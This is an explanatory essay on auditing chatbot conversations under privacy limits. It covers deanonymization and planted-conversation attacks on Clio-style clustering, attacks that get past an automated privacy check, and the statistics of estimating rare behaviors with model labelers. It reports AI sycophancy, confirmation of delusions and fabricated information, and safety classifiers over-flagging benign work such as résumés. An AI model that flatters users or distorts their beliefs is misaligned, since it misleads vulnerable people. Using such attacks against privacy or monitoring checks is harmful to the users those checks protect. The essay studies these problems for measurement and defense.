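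In another test, Razeghi added a new concept to the list and planted a controlled number of artificial records about it. The concept seldom appeared in the plan when there were few planted records, and appeared more often as their number grew. Noise is probably not the main reason it was missed. If 2,000 complaints spread their weight over 200 concepts, the average total is about ten, so a concept with five records would rarely rank among the top ten even in exact totals. The version that adds noise to every total could publish all 200 totals without weakening the privacy guarantee, and a total of five would then have an error of about 1.4.

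That total would still not be a count of conversations. If 0.8 of the weight of the tenant's conversation goes to housing and 0.2 to confirmed delusions, a hundred such conversations add only 20 to the total for delusions. Razeghi warns against reading the totals as the share of records that express a concept. To estimate prevalence, a company would have to count each conversation that expresses the rare concept as one full instance, as it could with a yes-or-no question.

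## How well do the protections hold against attempts to identify users?

Minimum cluster sizes, noise and vague titles all remove detail, especially about rare behaviors, but they should also make it harder for outsiders to identify the people whose conversations a company analyzes. How much harder depends on what the company would otherwise publish, most obviously transcripts with the names removed.

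### Transcripts without names

In December 2025, Anthropic released redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI tool asked 1,250 professionals how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published research and had a language model search the web for the publications. The model found the right ones for six interviews, for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes per interview. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard."

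Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and matched 43 of them, or 3.4%. The dataset has no list of identities, so they couldn't measure how many people they had missed. They then had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on people who had identified themselves publicly on Reddit, and the best models named the right person in about 48% of these.

Masking names and other named entities helped only a little. Wen and Li tested it on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person, and at least one model still did so in 85% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time. These people all had public web pages, so identification rates would be lower for the average chatbot user.

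A redacted transcript of the tenant's conversation would still describe the heating, the hallway light and the neighbors, and someone in her building could well recognize it. If Anthropic published only a cluster titled "Draft complaint letters to landlords," the title would be too vague for anyone to recognize her conversation or for researchers to see Claude's mistake.

### Clio's own test

Tamkin and colleagues tested how much private information remained after each stage of Clio. They counted as private anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15. A model rated the text on the scale used in Clio's final privacy check, where 1 and 2 fail and 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

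About 10% of raw conversations failed, compared with about 1.5% of the one- or two-sentence summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions scored 5, and a few scored 4.

These results depend on the model that gave the ratings. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 descriptions: 607 from real clusters and 630 altered copies containing invented private details. The model was right on 98% of them, so it made about 25 mistakes. If every mistake was a failure to notice private details, it missed about 4% of the altered copies.

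The test also covered too few descriptions for its result of zero failures to rule out a low failure rate. The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in its text and 25,000 in a table, which would make 50 or 250 descriptions at the 100 conversations per cluster used in its cost estimate. With 95% confidence, finding no failures among 50 descriptions rules out only failure rates above about 6%, and finding none among 250 rules out only rates above about 1.2%. A company that publishes thousands of clusters could therefore still expose some users despite this result.

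### Planted markers

A more direct test is to plant a known secret in the conversations and look for it in the output. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted markers in about 60% of them, such as an invented email address, a phone number or a unique phrase. A program then grouped the conversations and published a description of each group.

In the first setting, the descriptions included quotes from example conversations. In the second, Mehta kept the quotes but added two defenses: a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster, and a filter that deleted text formatted like an email address, phone number, postal code or one of the markers.

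| Setting | Clusters published | Published clusters containing markers | Descriptions that leaked a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted examples, no defenses | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| Quoted examples, minimum of 25 and filter | 32 | 32 | 0 |

The high leak rate in the first setting is expected because a description that quotes users repeats what they wrote. Clio avoids this by having a model describe the cluster in general terms.

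Mehta did not test the two defenses separately, but the filter probably provided nearly all the protection. The minimum removed 22 small clusters, or 41% of the total, but they held only about 7% of the markers and so probably a similar share of the conversations. All 32 remaining clusters contained markers, so a description that quoted their conversations could still have leaked one. The filter targeted text in the form of the markers, which makes a result of zero leaks much easier to reach.

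The test also counts only exact copies. A description that mentioned a developer in a certain town who announced a startup on a certain day would pass, even though it might identify one person.

### What Anthropic counts as harm

The safety of a release depends on what an attacker wants to learn and what they have to work with. Anthropic described both in a threat model, which it wrote for an outside audit in 2026 and later updated. The threat model covers the data the company shares with outside researchers, but not its internal use of Anthropic Insights or the security of its servers.

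The threat model covers four harms. An attacker might link a named person to something they discussed with Claude, or learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness. An attacker might also attribute a fact to a small, recognizable group, such as a local congregation, or connect an organization to an activity it has not made public. An attacker can do harm without narrowing a cluster down to one person. Anthropic considers it much worse for an attacker to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people than to do the same with a cluster about swimming.

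The imagined attacker is a competent outsider with access to the strongest AI models and anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, including social media, public records and earlier releases. The attacker also knows how Anthropic Insights works, what questions the researchers asked and how many conversations they sampled. Anthropic says it treats no part of the method as secret. By that standard, publishing the minimum cluster size would not weaken privacy, and would let readers work out what a missing category means.

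Facts about large populations are not harms under the threat model. If a study finds that some Claude users are looking for work, the finding applies to millions of people, and nobody can show that a particular person is one of them. Anthropic argues that removing such patterns would seriously damage the research. A pattern becomes a harm when the group is so small that belonging to it exposes someone. Findings that embarrass Anthropic are not privacy harms. Recovering a withheld count by subtraction is a harm only if it leads to one of the four harms. The threat model therefore gives no reason to withhold the overall rate at which Claude confirms delusions, however low or unflattering it is.

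### The audit by Imperial College London

Anthropic commissioned the audit because it hopes to open its data to more researchers, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The auditors came from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specializes in looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. They received the threat model and the clusters that Anthropic was about to publish from the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

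The team did not identify any user or find any violation of the threat model, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence. When many unrelated people use the same tool, their conversations can contain the same distinctive wording, which the model may include in its description of the cluster. Anthropic did not count this as a harm because the link revealed nothing about any identifiable person or organization.

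This is better evidence than Clio's own test, because the attackers were independent and could search for outside information. At the price Li paid, $1,000 would cover at least 2,000 attempts to identify someone. The link to the software project also shows that the team could trace distinctive wording when it was there.

Still, by Anthropic's account, nobody planted a secret for the audit team to find, so there is no way to tell how often the team would have detected a real leak. The team also examined clusters that Anthropic's staff had already read and edited by hand, so its result doesn't show how well the automated protections would have worked alone.

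A failed attack is also weak evidence that stronger ones would fail. In Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Anthropic can't take back published clusters once people have copied them, so the clusters have to withstand attacks by future models too.

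### The cost of higher minimums

In response to the open-source finding, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, change how the model writes descriptions so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases, and run the auditors' linking method on future data before release. It considers the higher minimum the most effective measure, because a tool would then need a very large number of users before it could appear.

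Anthropic has not announced the new minimum. If it rose from 15 to 100, a behavior would have to be about five times as common to have the same 95% chance of appearing.

The auditors found the problem in the text of a description. A count of "yes" answers to a question the researchers wrote in advance contains no text from users, so it can't reveal a tool in this way. But Anthropic also withholds small counts of this kind. Unless it sets a separate minimum for them, the change will hide more of the rare faults to fix a problem that these counts don't have.

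### An attacker who plants conversations

The auditors worked from published data, as the threat model assumes. An attacker could also create Claude accounts and plant conversations meant to end up in the same cluster as a particular person's. A minimum cluster size would then offer little protection, because the attacker can supply most of the cluster. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attack on their own copy of Clio. In each trial, they hid one artificial medical conversation among 1,000 public ones and tried to learn the person's disease from the published cluster descriptions.

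When Clio ran on Claude models and the attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, the attack correctly identified the person's disease in 39% of cases. A model given the same facts without Clio's output was right in 22%. A more cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a description clearly matched the person, gave an answer in 17% of cases and was right every time.

Larger samples offered more protection. With five known symptoms, the cautious attack gave an answer for 26% of the targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000. Even in the largest sample, it was right every time it answered.

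Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's automated privacy check on 163 descriptions that had revealed the disease, using four families of models, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top score of 5. The reason given in the output was that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age, gender and symptoms were general information. But age, gender and symptoms together were enough to pick out the target. This also weakens the 2024 finding that no cluster description contained private information, because that finding came from a similar check.

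Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward." It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question to target. The planted conversations would also have to enter the random sample, form a cluster above the minimum size and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They add that Anthropic itself has reported malicious actors sending Claude very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic answers that researchers never run the system themselves and that its staff review every study design.

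Anthropic's argument from sampling is strong for an attack on one chosen person. Annamalai and colleagues always included the target's conversation in the data. If Anthropic sampled 1% of its traffic, the conversation would have only a 1% chance of being included, and a 2% success rate would fall to 1 in 5,000. The argument from human review is weaker, because the attack worked almost as often with Claude models when Annamalai and colleagues changed it so that the descriptions would look harmless to a reviewer.

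The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted in *Research highlight*, notes that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against attackers who can add their own data. He argues that a company should at least explain why it doesn't need a provable guarantee. But he allows that Clio might not need one in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason no longer holds, because Anthropic published the clusters from the three outside studies in August 2026.

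### What a formal guarantee covers

Differential privacy is designed for attackers like this. Its guarantee holds whatever other conversations are in the data, so planting conversations doesn't weaken it. Google's study of image requests limited epsilon to 0.04, which means that including the target's conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most about 4%, apart from the small allowance δ.

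At a large epsilon, the guarantee means very little, although the noise may still help. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania that used a list of diseases as its keywords. With Claude models, the cautious attack was right in 48% of the cases where it gave an answer at an epsilon of 25, and in 65% at an epsilon of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions. An epsilon of 25 formally allows one conversation to multiply the probability of a result by up to about 72 billion, so a better attack might reveal much more without violating the guarantee.

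Even with a small epsilon, differential privacy protects only the unit it is defined for, which in Urania is a conversation rather than a person. The guarantee also covers only what the system publishes, so it doesn't stop an employee with access from reading a stored conversation or an intruder from stealing it.

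## How can an automated labeler be checked when nobody may read the conversations?

A rule against reading conversations keeps employees from prying, but it also stops researchers from checking labels against the text. This may matter little for a common behavior, where a modest error rate barely changes the estimate, but when a behavior is rare, ordinary conversations mislabeled as examples of it can outnumber the real ones many times over.

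### Why false positives outnumber rare cases

Suppose a company runs an automated labeler on a million conversations, and the chatbot confirmed a delusion in 1 of every 10,000. The labeler detects 90% of true cases, so it finds 90 of the 100. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 conversations. If the company counts all 1,090 or so flags as true cases, it reports about eleven times the true rate.

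A better detection rate would hardly help, because finding all 100 cases would add only ten correct flags, while halving the false positive rate would remove 500 false ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a model labels posts that may break the rules. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. The researchers therefore write the model's instructions mainly to keep false positives down.

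A company that knows both error rates can correct for them. If p is the true prevalence, then

flagged share = detection rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade text. In the example, it gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.01%, which matches the true rate.

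The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false positive rate has a large effect on the result. The table shows what the company would report if it entered the wrong rate.

| False positive rate the company assumes | Corrected cases per million | Compared with the true 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,211 | 12 times too high |
| 0.05% | 656 | 6.6 times too high |
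| 0.09% | 211 | 2.1 times too high |
| 0.10% (correct) | 100 | correct |
| 0.11% | −11 | impossible |

A mistake about the detection rate distorts the estimate much less. If the company believed the rate was 80% when it was 90%, its estimate would be about 13% too high.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. It treats a prevalence of about one in a thousand as the point where any labeler that isn't nearly perfect produces more false positives than true cases, making the corrected count meaningless. The study applies the correction only to reports selected by an earlier step, where true cases are presumably far more common. The screening model that Sharma and colleagues used may help in a similar way. An ordinary coding session has to pass the screen before Claude Opus 4.5 rates it, so the system has two chances to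 discard it, although the screen also loses some true cases.

A change in the false positive rate can also look like a trend. Suppose the company updates its labeler, and the false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12% while the chatbot behaves exactly as before. The flags rise from about 1,090 to 1,290. If the company still subtracts 0.10%, the corrected rate more than triples, and the chatbot seems to have become much worse. Pinterest treats sudden increases as suspect for this reason. Its staff run the labeler again on the same posts and send the positives that most influence the result to specialists. A company that uses aggregate-only analysis could rerun the labeler but couldn't have specialists read the conversations.

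Labelers can also miss most of the cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked AI agents handling customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the defects. In one test it flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak labeler also makes the correction less stable, because the formula divides by a small number. At a detection rate of 20%, a mistake about the false positive rate affects the estimate about 4.5 times as much as it would at 90%.

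### What a small audit can prove

For a common behavior, a small audit is often enough. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a program to look for security flaws in add-on packages of instructions for AI agents, and the program flagged 26.1% of them. In an audit of 200 packages, the program had caught 52 of the 63 with flaws and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 without. Correcting for these errors changed the estimate only slightly, to 26.5%.

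A labeler with the same error rates would be useless for a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag about 58,000, of which about 83 would be real. An audit of 200 would also be too small to show whether a better labeler was good enough. If reviewers read 200 conversations without the behavior and find that the labeler flagged none of them, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because a labeler that wrong would pass such a test 5% of the time. The limit falls only in proportion to the number of conversations the reviewers read:

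| Conversations without the behavior that reviewers read, finding no false flags | Highest plausible false positive rate | Possible false flags in a million | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 | 3 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

For a behavior with 100 true cases in a million, only the last row keeps the possible false flags well below the number of real cases, and that row assumes the reviewers find no mistakes. If the labeler wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations, a sample of 300,000 would probably contain about three such errors, so showing that the rate is lower would take a better labeler or a larger sample.

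Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes far less time. If reviewers read a random 200 of the 1,090 flagged conversations and found 17 real cases, the company could estimate that 8.5% of the flags were real, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 13%. That would put the number of real cases among the flags between about 55 and 145, after a little over three hours of reading. The company wouldn't need to know the labeler's false positive rate. But most of the 200 private conversations would belong to people the labeler had flagged by mistake.

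This audit still wouldn't show how many cases the labeler missed. In the example, the ten missed cases are spread among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers read 300 public chatbot conversations and judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. They agreed on only 62%. Many of the disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one in which the user wrote "Hi" and got a greeting in return. A clearer definition would probably have settled those cases, but not all the difficult ones. Someone who read the tenant's conversation would have to judge whether a neighbor could be signaling with the hallway light, and the transcript might not contain enough information to be sure.

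### What Anthropic's staff checked in Clio

In the 2024 evaluation of Clio, Tamkin and colleagues read 200 conversations and compared them with their model-written summaries. Half came from a random sample, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half as possibly harmful. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate, 93% in the random half and 98% in the flagged half.

The 100 random conversations had about a 1% chance of including a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, so the check provides almost no information about summaries of rare faults. A 7% error rate in the random half is harmless only if the errors are unrelated to the behavior the analyst is counting.

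The reviewers and Claude then rated how concerning each of the same 200 conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.84, where 1 means that both put the conversations in the same order. This is strong agreement about order, but it doesn't show whether Claude and the reviewers used the same threshold for each score. If the reviewers gave scores from 1 to 4 and Claude rated every conversation exactly one point higher, the rank correlation would be 1, yet Claude would find far more "very concerning" conversations than the reviewers did. The mix of conversations probably raised the correlation, because half were flagged and half were random, and a model could get a fairly high score just by telling the two halves apart. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they intended to use the scores only for comparisons.

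They then used the scores to test the classifiers that Anthropic uses to catch harmful conversations. In a random sample of 500,000 conversations, they treated Claude's scores as the ground truth and compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

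The comparison showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of role-play with sensitive themes that Claude considered concerning.

But this was a model checking other models, so it could find mistakes only where they disagreed. If both Claude and the classifiers found nothing wrong with the tenant's complaint letter, the comparison would count her conversation as a success. Cluster averages also hide isolated cases. In a cluster of 1,000 otherwise harmless conversations, scoring one as a 5 instead of a 1 would raise the average by 0.004.

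According to Anthropic's 2026 guidance, the accuracy figures in the Clio paper come from questions about the topic of each conversation. The paper did not validate questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behavior or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic asks researchers not to cite the figures in support of such results. The rates that matter most for safety depend on these kinds of judgments.

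### Checks on judgments about behavior

Some later studies did test automated judgments of behavior against human readers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes one test, from a study of emotional conversations with Claude. Three reviewers labeled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug. The reviewers had first practiced on 11 others and settled their disagreements. Claude's labels matched theirs in 89.8% of conversations on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and in 84.3% on the type of conversation.

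These figures are good enough for common behaviors, but agreement is a poor measure for rare ones. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a labeler that always answered "no" would agree with a careful reader 99.99% of the time. Agreement of 90% also leaves room for many false positives. Across the study's roughly 4.5 million conversations, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 45,000 wrong flags.

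For the study of reality distortion, one person labeled 50 conversations, including extra severe cases, on seven measures. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude chose the same severity level as this person about 75% of the time and came within one level more than 95% of the time. They describe the validation of the rarest behaviors as "more limited." Adding severe cases was sensible, since a random 50 would almost certainly have contained none. But even if Claude had labeled 50 ordinary conversations perfectly, its false positive rate could still have been as high as 5.8%.

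An error of one level can also matter a great deal at the top of the scale. If moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones, and the model rates a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, the count of severe cases doubles, even though each mistaken rating is off by only one level.

In OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated pipeline to classify a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. No one on the research team saw users' messages, according to a summary by the HBS AI Institute. A critical review on the blog Thoughtful Technologist reports that the team tested the classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations and that the human reviewers often disagreed with each other.

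### Why a test on public data may not carry over

An automated labeler can be checked on public conversations, which anyone may read, but it may still make errors on private ones. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, some questions that worked on WildChat, a public dataset, did not work properly on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch there because nobody can read the conversations.

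A labeler's false positive rate depends on what it reads, so a rate measured on public conversations may be wrong for a company's own traffic. Suppose a labeler looks for chatbots confirming users' delusions and sometimes wrongly flags fiction, where a chatbot may tell a character that the king's spies are everywhere. It wrongly flags 2% of fiction and 0.01% of everything else. If fiction makes up 20% of the public collection, the measured false positive rate is about 0.41%. If fiction makes up only 5% of the company's traffic, the company's real rate is about 0.11%. If confirmed delusions are rare enough, a company that used the public rate to correct its own count would get a negative number.

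The corrected count can also be too high. This happens if the company's traffic contains a kind of conversation that the labeler wrongly flags and that is missing from the public data, because the measured false positive rate will then be too low. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare WildChat with Claude's traffic and found many requests in WildChat for help writing prompts for an image generator, a use that did not stand out in Claude's traffic.

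WildChat is also old. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), it contains about a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A labeler that detects flattery by those models may miss the way a 2026 version of Claude flatters users, so the detection rate may not carry over either.

Pinterest avoids both problems because its reviewers are allowed to look at the content. Every day, Dobi and colleagues send a random part of the labeled sample to human reviewers, who measure the labeler's error rates on the same kind of posts that the company is counting. The team cautions that checking a convenient set of posts instead would give the wrong error rates, because the labeler may do worse on the posts that many people see.

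### Forced answers and exaggerated labels

A question's wording alone can create false positives, as with the forced answers that Anthropic warns about. Even Clio's yes-or-no filter required the model to answer "Yes" or "No" without comment, so the model could not indicate doubt.

A separate 2026 study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a classifier that had to label each message as "asking," "doing" or "expressing." One of the researchers labeled about 50 conversations from each country without knowing the classifier's answers. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that the researcher considered "expressing," but the researcher agreed with only 35% of its "expressing" labels. It therefore counted about 2.2 times as many as the researcher did. Many of the conversations it wrongly labeled "expressing" were requests for help in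 which the user had also disclosed something personal. The study treats the classifier's figure as a noisy upper bound. The researchers could know this only because a person had read some of the conversations.

Claude tends to describe clusters too negatively, partly because Clio's instructions tell it to be specific about harmful subjects. The names and descriptions also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a reader may assume they describe a typical one. Anthropic says the descriptions favor catching every harm over avoiding false alarms. This suits staff who are looking for abuse and can investigate further, but it makes counts of harmful conversations too high.

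Other researchers have measured this tilt on text they could check. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had a model search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable. The model found evidence of mental ill health in 29.4% of incidents. Correcting for mistakes that human reviewers found lowered that estimate to 22.9%, and the estimates for the other kinds of vulnerability fell too. If the model missed no real cases, the difference corresponds to a false positive rate of about 8%. The correction lowered the estimate for this common category by less than a quarter, but at the same false positive rate, a labeler would produce more than 800 false flags for every real case of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

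The tilt does not make every published rate too high, since the judge caught only a fifth of defects. When a question has a narrow definition and a "no" option, the model may instead miss subtle cases, such as the tenant's. Unless someone can read a sample, the company doesn't know whether its count is too high or too low.

### Partial checks that remain possible

Anthropic allows a few employees to read conversations, for example to audit its safety systems. They could find false positives among the flagged conversations, and false positives are a larger problem than missed cases when a behavior is rare. But the conversations they read during routine enforcement are a poor basis for estimating a rate, because they are selected for seeming suspicious rather than at random. These employees would also seldom see a case that no system had flagged.

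Researchers can check the labeler on conversations that users have agreed to share without breaking a privacy promise. But people who report a bug or send feedback may have had unusual conversations, and 100 shared conversations would be very unlikely to include a behavior that occurs once in 10,000. A user whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed may also see no reason to complain.

Artificial conversations can supply the missing cases. If a company writes 300 conversations in which a chatbot confirms a delusion, and the labeler finds all of them, its detection rate for conversations like these is at least 99% with 95% confidence. The company can also generate hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations and count the false flags without anyone reading private text. Both results depend on how closely the artificial conversations resemble real ones. Models tend to write clear examples,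 while a real confirmed delusion may take up one sentence of a 30-reply conversation about heating. Models may also avoid harmful material, and Claude's reluctance to write it weakened Clio's reconstruction test. The false flags that matter most may come from unusual conversations that nobody would think to invent.

For some questions, researchers can check the model's answers against an outside record. METR had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would take people without AI, including tasks from an earlier study in which developers' actual times were known. Claude's estimates correlated with those times. No such record exists for most harmful behavior in private conversations.

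A company can also use Clio to group the flagged conversations and describe each group. This is roughly how Tamkin and colleagues noticed that the safety classifiers were flagging Dungeons & Dragons characters, and it would also show if a labeler for delusions was mostly flagging fiction. The method finds only mistakes that are numerous and similar enough to form a cluster, and it relies on the model's descriptions, which may be exaggerated.

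The easiest check is to run a second model on the same conversations. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, one of the two models must be wrong wherever they disagree. Suppose one flags 1,090 conversations, the other flags 300, and 250 are on both lists. They disagree about 890 conversations, so together they have made at least 890 mistakes. The company can conclude that the labels are unreliable, but it can't tell from this check which model to trust.

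The company might then count only the conversations that both models flag. If each has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would both flag 81 real cases and about one false positive in a million conversations. That count would be almost good enough to publish without a correction. But if each model also flags a fifth of the other's false positives, about 200 remain, and most of the flags are again wrong.

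Models probably share many of their mistakes. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that false positives are usually posts that come close to breaking the rule, where any two labelers are likely to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three models was still better than a typical single model at finding violations and avoiding false flags, which they could measure because people had labeled the same posts. When nobody has read a conversation, two models can agree on it and both be wrong, and their agreement can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

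## What do the published rates of rare behaviors support?

Companies publish rates of rare behaviors, but almost nobody can check the labels against the conversations. The reliability of these rates depends on which conversations the company sampled, what it told the labeler to count and how often the labeler was wrong. Sharma and colleagues are unusually open about all three, which makes their rate of 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations, one of the best documented.

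### The rate of severe reality distortion

Sharma and colleagues sampled consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. About 60% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate describes a mixture of models in one week. Privacy restrictions also limited the analysis to single conversations. If Claude humors the same false belief a little in each of ten conversations, all ten may be rated mild.

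Before the main labeling, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the team holds that a model should not empower harmful goals. So if a man wanted help harassing a neighbor and Claude assured him that the neighbor was a spy, the conversation would not count as a case.

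The screen kept almost 90% of relevant conversations in the team's test, but "relevant" meant a moderate or severe rating on any of seven measures. Severe reality distortion made up a small share of these conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user, another of the seven measures, were more than four times as common. If 5 of every 100 relevant conversations involved severe distortion, the screen could discard all five, and five others, and still keep 90%.

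Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations on seven scales. Three covered distortion of the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, and four covered circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. On the scale for beliefs, a reply is rated mild if Claude fails to correct a minor factual error, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The tenant's conversation could be rated moderate or severe, depending on whether the labeler considers her idea about the hallway light questionable or delusional.

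The published rate depends heavily on the boundary between moderate and severe. To describe the kinds of distortion, the team analyzed 132 clusters made from 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. If those were all such conversations in the sample, there were about five moderate ratings for every severe one. At that ratio, rating a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe would by itself make the published rate 2.4 times too high. An error of this size is possible, since the human check found agreement on the exact level only about 75% of the time.

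The category is also broader than delusions. In the clusters, Claude most often distorted a user's view by agreeing too readily, followed by giving precise answers to questions nobody can answer. Making up information was less common. The most frequent subject was what other people think and feel, as when Claude tells a user that their partner is clearly a narcissist. These findings combine moderate and severe cases, and a model produced them by reading the cluster descriptions, so they give only a rough idea of what the 0.076% contains. They are still a reason not to treat the whole figure as a rate of reinforced psychosis.

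Separate figures cover conversations in which the distortion seemed to have had an effect. Signs of distorted action, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written, appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600 (95% interval 0.016% to 0.021%). The labeler found no such signs for value judgments. Sharma and colleagues think these estimates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to mention it. False positives, however, raise the estimates. If the labeler wrongly saw signs of distorted action in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, these errors would make up more than half of the 0.018%.

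The study's finding that moderate and severe distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 comes from different data, the conversations that users shared with Anthropic by rating a reply. The rise was clearest after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any model, partly because the people who send feedback may have changed. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to distorted conversations more often than to others. If satisfied users became more willing to rate replies, the share of distorted conversations in the feedback would rise even if Claude behaved as before.

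The contrast between topics is more convincing. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. Labeling mistakes that were equally common on every topic could not produce that gap. The labeler may well make more mistakes in conversations about feelings, but those mistakes would have to be very common to account for most of the 8%.

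Because of this gap, the overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations. If its share grew to 60% and the rate within each topic stayed the same, the overall rate could fall by almost a third, and the company might mistake this for an improvement in the model.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured a more common fault, sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The company sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. One classifier picked out the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second looked for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion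 to their merit and spoke frankly.

The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

The filter for unique users keeps a few heavy users from dominating the count, but it gives a daily user the same weight as someone who asked once. If frequent users encounter more sycophancy, it occurs in more than 9% of all guidance conversations.

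The 9% is also a share of only a small part of the 639,000 conversations. It corresponds to about 3,400 conversations, or 0.5% of the total. Neither percentage is the rate of sycophancy across all of Claude's traffic, because the company did not look for it in other kinds of conversation, such as requests for feedback on an essay.

Sycophancy is common, so labeling mistakes affect its estimated rate less than they affect the rate of severe reality distortion. If the classifier finds 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, the true rate would be about 7% by the correction formula from epidemiology. For severe reality distortion, that false positive rate alone would produce about 40 times as many flags as Sharma and colleagues reported.

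Sampling error is also small for the larger topics. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 4,500, so the margin of error on the 25% rate is little more than one percentage point. The margin is wider for spirituality, one of five topics that together make up less than a quarter of the conversations. If spirituality accounted for 1% of the conversations, the 95% interval around its 38% rate would run from about 33% to 43%, still far above the average.

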